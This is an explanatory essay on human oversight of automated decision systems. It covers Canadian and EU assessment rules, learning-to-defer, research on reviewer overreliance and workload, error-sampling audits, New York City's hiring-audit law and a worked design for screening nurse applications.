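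Canada amended its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in June 2025 to strengthen testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) had proposed that people be able to override the software at every level and to review its output for accuracy at levels III and IV.

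Two of the scoring rules have odd effects. The first deducts 15 percent from a system's risk score if the department earns at least 80 percent of the points for reducing risk. Without the deduction, a system with 90 risk points scores 53 percent, which puts it at level III, where a person must make the final decision. With it, the system has 76.5 points, or 45 percent, and drops to level II, where that is no longer required. Risk-reducing measures such as consultation and audit trails are worth having, but they don't make a wrongful refusal any less harmful to the person refused. Under the second rule, departments are told to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, so a department that knows little about its system's risks may get a lower risk score.

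In *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a parliamentary question, Canada's immigration department (IRCC) reported its visitor visa triage system as level II. At that level, the directive would have let software refuse applicants, but IRCC chose a stricter rule. Its *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* states that none of its AI tools can make or recommend refusals. *Uses of technology across the department*, also from IRCC, explains that software approves the eligibility part of routine applications, then an officer checks whether the person is admissible and makes the final decision. The officer can overturn a mistaken approval, and if the software fails to approve an eligible applicant, an officer must still consider the application before anyone can refuse it.

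This rule limits wrongful refusals by software, but applicants can still suffer from delay. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the official assessment of the visa system with applicants' discussions on Reddit. It found that the assessment did not adequately capture the effects of waiting, and that applicants relied on one another to guess how officers reached decisions. Canada's public register of AI systems does little to help them. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examined all 409 entries and found that they systematically obscured the discretion and training of the people who run the systems.

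#### The EU's fundamental rights assessment

*Article 27* of the EU AI Act requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. They must describe how they will use the system, how often and for how long, which groups it is likely to affect, and what specific harm those groups risk. They must also describe how people will oversee the system and what they will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

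The duty covers public bodies and private companies that provide public services, as well as certain uses in credit and insurance. An immigration agency or a public hospital would have to do an assessment, but a private warehouse that uses software to dismiss workers generally would not. Under the article, the deployer must send the results to a regulator but does not have to wait for permission.

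Deployers may reuse parts of the data protection assessment that the GDPR already requires. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights groups, warns that some will treat the older assessment as sufficient, even though such assessments tend to focus on data security. It also notes that public authorities have a longer transition, until August 2030. Neither the Canadian nor the European form requires an agency to say in advance what evidence would persuade it to abandon the project, so an assessment can easily become a description of a decision the agency has already made.

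### Dividing cases between software and people

An agency that goes ahead has to choose which cases people will review. Checking every case may leave only seconds for each, while checking none leaves the software in charge. David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed a more selective method in *Predict Responsibly* (2018), which they called learning to defer. The software refers case x to a person when

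Lₘ(x) > Lₕ(x) + c

Here Lₘ(x) is the loss expected if the model decides, Lₕ(x) is the loss expected if a person decides, and c is the cost of the review. A simpler system would refer every case that is difficult for the model, while learning to defer also takes into account whether a person is likely to do better.

A hospital might use software to decide which nurses to interview. Suppose the hospital counts each wrong decision as a loss of 100 points and a ten-minute review as a loss of 5 points. A 30 percent chance of error is then an expected loss of 30 points.

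| Application | Software decides | Person decides, including review | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional CV | 4 | 3 + 5 = 8 | Software |
| Nurse trained abroad | 30 | 12 + 5 = 17 | Person |
| CV with very little detail | 30 | 28 + 5 = 33 | Software |

The last result is uncomfortable because the rule leaves a case with software that is wrong 30 percent of the time. A recruiter would do slightly better, but not by enough to justify ten minutes' work. It would be sensible to ask the applicant for more detail, but the rule does not include that option. The rule also gives no weight to an applicant's interest in having a person consider her case, though the hospital could account for this by setting a lower review cost.

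#### When reviewers are overloaded

Suppose the rule refers 600 applications like the second one. Reviewing each for ten minutes would take 100 hours, and reviewers would make about 72 mistakes, compared with 180 by the software. But the hospital has only 25 hours of recruiters' time. If recruiters rush through all 600 in two and a half minutes each and their error rate rises to 28 percent, they make 168 mistakes, only 12 fewer than the software. If they review 150 properly and leave 450 to the software, the total is 153. With too few reviewers, the hospital can reduce mistakes by referring fewer cases, but hiring more recruiters would reduce them further.

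#### When nobody knows how accurate the reviewers are

The rule also requires an estimate of how often people are wrong about each kind of case. If recruiters misjudge 27 percent of nurses trained abroad instead of 12 percent, the total for a review is 27 + 5 = 32 points, and referral makes matters worse. Courts and immigration agencies have particular trouble estimating this error rate because the selective labels problem hides many of their mistakes. If an agency treats its officers' past decisions as the correct answers, the officers will appear never to have made a mistake.

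Madras and his co-authors used the COMPAS data in some of their experiments and found that having a model defer some cases to decision-makers could improve accuracy and fairness, even when those decision-makers were biased. However, they simulated the decision-makers. Real decision-makers vary, and in a study by Angelova and colleagues, most bail judges made worse decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it.

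Another weakness of learning to defer is that the software may be confidently wrong. If it misreads a nurse's CV and drops six years of her experience, it may classify her as clearly underqualified and never refer her case to a person. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between handover, where a person takes over a case the software cannot handle, and error detection, where a person notices that its output is wrong. Learning to defer organises handover, but the hospital still has to look for errors among the cases the software kept.

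### What the reviewer sees, and when

The order in which reviewers see information can affect their decisions. In *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process* (2024), Ujué Agudo and colleagues asked people to judge a series of defendants with help from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice made their judgements less accurate, particularly when they saw it before forming their own view. An agency can therefore ask reviewers to record a provisional decision before they see the AI system's advice.

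That protection also makes people less likely to accept good advice. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested it with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Those who recorded their own findings first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. They seem to have become more attached to their answers after committing to them.

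In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos compared several ways of making people think about an AI's advice. Their 199 participants chose healthier ingredients for meals with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with simply showing an explanation, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. People who enjoy thinking hard benefited more. Waiting could also slow down large caseloads, since a 30-second pause on each of 3,000 applications would take 25 hours.

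Showing people how uncertain a model is has had mixed results. Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found in 2020 that confidence scores helped people judge when to trust a model but did not make their final decisions more accurate. People can only correct an uncertain prediction if they have knowledge that the model lacks. The wording of a language model's answers may also matter. In an experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024), 404 people answered medical questions with help from a fictional search engine. They agreed with it less and were more accurate when its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but".

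Explanations are the most popular remedy, and one of the best tests of them comes from medicine. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 clinicians descriptions of patients with breathing problems. The study used AI models, some of them deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in older patients. The explanations highlighted the parts of an X-ray that had influenced the model.

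| Help given | Change in accuracy from 73% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered only about two of the eleven points lost to the biased model, and that difference could be due to chance. Some pointed to plainly irrelevant parts of the image, yet clinicians often still followed the advice. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations can reduce overreliance when they make checking much easier, for example by marking the route through a difficult maze. A hiring tool could make checking easier by showing the recruiter the six years of experience it left out, next to the CV page that lists them.

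Sometimes the best design is to hide a tool's label from the person making the decision. In an assessment of some rule-based tools that sort applications, IRCC (2023) reports that it trains officers not to let the sorting influence their decisions. Telling people to be careful may achieve little, as in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. If officers should ignore a label, it would be safer not to show it to them.

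### Time, authority and training

A well-designed screen is of limited use to someone with an unmanageable task. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes workshops with 12 people who had experience of marking students' work. They had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Most began by re-marking every answer themselves but soon found this unworkable. Many felt frustrated, bored or useless.

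The participants had not been told clearly what overseeing the system meant, so they did the job they already knew. Several also disliked taking marks away from students. One was happier after narrowing the task to finding students who would fail because the AI had been too strict. This approach would also suit hiring, because a recruiter could start with capable applicants just below the threshold instead of checking everyone equally.

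All four groups added ways to sort or group the answers when they designed their own screens. Two left out the button for accepting each mark, because it tempted people to do all the marking again. Leaving it out might work for coursework, but a manager who dismisses someone should have to make an actual decision, and some laws require it. Nobody tested whether the screens designed in the workshops helped people find more errors.

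The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, gives more specific advice on workload. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends a maximum number of cases per shift, no other duties during oversight, changes of task to keep reviewers from acting out of habit, and breaks after emotionally demanding decisions. These recommendations are not measured results, but the problem they address has occurred in practice. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* summarises a case in which advisers had the authority to override a system's classifications but often could not use it because of excessive workloads, poor training and pressure from their organisation.

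The content of training also matters. *Check the Box!* (2023), by Cordula Kupfer and colleagues, reports an experiment on selecting job applicants in which people checked the system's recommendations more thoroughly after learning that it could make errors, but not after being reminded that they were responsible for the decision. Showing staff real examples of the tool's mistakes is therefore probably more useful than lecturing them on accountability. European employers now have slightly more freedom over training, because the 2026 amendments to the AI Act replaced a general duty to ensure staff know enough about AI with a duty to support their learning, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The separate duty to assign trained overseers to high-risk systems remains.

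### Checking the system while it runs

Many organisations measure oversight by counting how often reviewers override the software, but this count is easy to misread. In each row below, a reviewer overrode the software in 20 of 1,000 decisions.

| Software and reviewer | Software's errors | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate software, careful reviewer | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
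| Poor software, inattentive reviewer | 200 | 20 | 0 | 180 |
| Average software, random overrides | 100 | 2 | 18 | 116 |

All three reviewers have an override rate of 2 percent, but the first is doing an excellent job, the second is close to rubber-stamping, and decisions would be better without the third. A high rate is also hard to interpret, because it may come from an attentive reviewer, a prejudiced one or a bad tool. The EDPS advises against using any system that needs frequent intervention to avoid harm.

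#### Planted errors

One way to tell these reviewers apart is to plant errors and see who finds them. Airports, for example, add fake images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. Suppose a hospital adds 50 invented applications with obvious mistakes to its recruiters' work, and they catch 30, or 60 percent. If they also caught 30 real errors over the same period, there were probably about 50 real errors in total, and the recruiters missed about 20. This estimate holds only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

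Planted errors may also keep people alert by making errors less rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed in 2005 that people searching images for an object missed it 7 percent of the time when half the images contained one, but 30 percent of the time when only one in a hundred did. So the fewer mistakes software makes, the less likely its reviewers are to notice them. A court cannot put an invented defendant in front of a judge, but it can use old cases in training. The EDPS recommends planting errors only where nobody will suffer from them.

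#### Samples of rejections and reversals

Reviewers need to check a random sample of ordinary decisions, including those nobody has complained about. As an example, the EDPS suggests examining 10 percent of the logs, including both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. Rejections deserve particular attention because wrongful ones are rarely discovered without a review.

To estimate how often it wrongly refuses people, an agency needs to review a sample of cases as well as count reversals on appeal. Suppose it refuses 1,000 people, 20 appeal and 10 win. The agency could accurately report that half of its contested decisions were wrong or that it had to reverse only 1 percent of its refusals, but neither figure shows how many of the 980 people who did not appeal were refused by mistake. A second official could roughly estimate that number by reading 100 of their files without seeing the first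 decision.

The second reading should be independent. In a 2023 study by Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues on predicting reoffending, groups that discussed cases relied on the AI more than individuals did, whether or not the AI was right.

#### The power to stop

Someone must also be able to act on bad results. The EDPS recommends what factories call "stop-the-line" authority, which lets an overseer halt the whole system without fear of punishment. An agency can make this power easier to use by deciding in advance when to halt the system, such as after a certain number of errors in the monthly sample, so that junior officials don't have to argue with a director about whether a problem is serious enough.

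That power is only credible if the agency can manage without the software. After two years of approving summaries, officers may have lost the habit of reading full transcripts, and the agency may have cut the staff who used to read them. The EDPS therefore suggests periodically testing how well people decide without the system.

### New York City's hiring audits

Internal checks depend on an organisation's willingness to look for its own mistakes. New York City tried to add an outside check with Local Law 144, which it passed in 2021 and began to enforce in July 2023. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), employers that use an automated hiring tool must have it independently audited for bias before first use and every year afterwards, and must publish a summary of the audit. They must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice.

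The audit compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. If a tool selects 30 percent of men and 24 percent of women, the women's impact ratio is 24/30, or 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. The audit leaves out age and disability, two of the grounds in Derek Mobley's case against Workday. It also does not test whether the tool selects good applicants, and a tool that picked applicants at random would get close to a perfect ratio of 1.

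Compliance was hard to measure. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output outweighs every other factor or replaces or overrules human judgement, and each employer decides whether its tool meets that test. An employer that says its recruiters make the decisions need not publish anything, and outsiders cannot tell whether it is right.

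Auditors also had problems. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Lara Groves, Jacob Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked with the law. The interviewees reported great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors, and disagreement about which tools the law covered. Groves and colleagues concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing system.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reached a similar view of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department waited for complaints and received only two in two years. Few were likely, since applicants seldom know that software rejected them. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, three-quarters were misdirected. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 possible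 cases at the same companies.

New York's experience strongly suggests that a law should not rely on employers to decide whether it covers them, or on applicants to report employers who decide wrongly. It is weaker evidence against auditing itself, because so few employers published an audit.

### A design for hiring nurses

A public hospital in the EU receives 3,000 applications a year for nursing posts. Because nurses are scarce, it interviews everyone who meets a published standard, so inviting one applicant does not take an interview away from another. The figures that follow are invented, and nobody has tested the whole combination.

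Before the hospital buys anything, two recruiters and the software independently assess 300 past applications. Experienced nurses settle the disagreements, which lets the hospital estimate how often people and software are wrong about each kind of application, including those from nurses trained abroad. The hospital also completes its Article 27 assessment and writes down which results would make it drop the project.

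The software may invite people but not reject them, as in Canada's visa system. It first compares each applicant with the official register of nurses. It finds no match for 1,000, and a recruiter spends a minute looking each one up. In this example, all 1,000 are unregistered, so the hospital cannot employ them. Of the other 2,000, the software invites 400 who clearly meet the standard. Recruiters read the remaining 1,600 applications, with ten minutes for each and a limit of 30 a day.

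The recruiter records a decision and a one-line reason before the software's rating appears. She can then change her decision, but has to give a reason either way, so agreeing with the software is no quicker than disagreeing. For a random tenth of applications, the rating never appears. If recruiters reject noticeably more people when they can see the rating, the hospital knows that the software is influencing rejections, even though it cannot reject anyone itself.

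Recruiters reject 1,400 of the 1,600 applications. A colleague who sees neither the first decision nor the software's rating reads 140 of the rejected applications. If she finds seven people who should have had an interview, the hospital invites them and estimates that about 70 of the 1,400 were wrongly rejected, with a plausible range of roughly 35 to 140. It then looks for a pattern, such as a type of foreign qualification that recruiters do not recognise, and rereads every rejected application that fits. The recruiters also receive 60 planted applications a year with ratings that are plainly too low. The hospital suspends the software if recruiters miss the error in more than a third of these, or if the second reader disagrees with more than 14 of the 140 rejections.

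Every rejected applicant learns what part the software played, the main reason for the decision, and what the software recorded about her. A nurse whose record is missing six years of experience can see the gap and ask another recruiter to review her application while posts are still open. All applicants get their answers on the same day, so those the software did not invite wait no longer than the rest. Once a year an outside auditor checks a fresh sample drawn from the complete log, so the hospital cannot choose the files, and publishes the results.

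The table compares the hours this takes with the hours the hospital would need if recruiters checked the register and read the applications themselves.

| Task | Without software | With the controlled system |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the register, 1 minute each | 3,000 checks: 50 hours | 1,000 checks: 17 hours |
| Reading applications, 10 minutes each | 2,000 read: 333 hours | 1,600 read: 267 hours |
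| Second readings, 10 minutes each | – | 140 read: 23 hours |
| Planted applications, 10 minutes each | – | 60 read: 10 hours |
| Challenges from applicants, 20 minutes each | 120 reviews: 40 hours | 120 reviews: 40 hours |
| Total | 423 hours | 357 hours |

The system saves about 66 hours a year, less than two weeks of one recruiter's time, not counting the cost of the software, the trial and the auditor. A hospital this size could reasonably decide not to buy it and instead spend a few hours giving its recruiters' own rejections a second reading. A national health service with 30,000 applications would save about 1,000 hours on checking and reading. It would not need samples ten times larger to learn as much from them, so the checks might still take only 33 hours.
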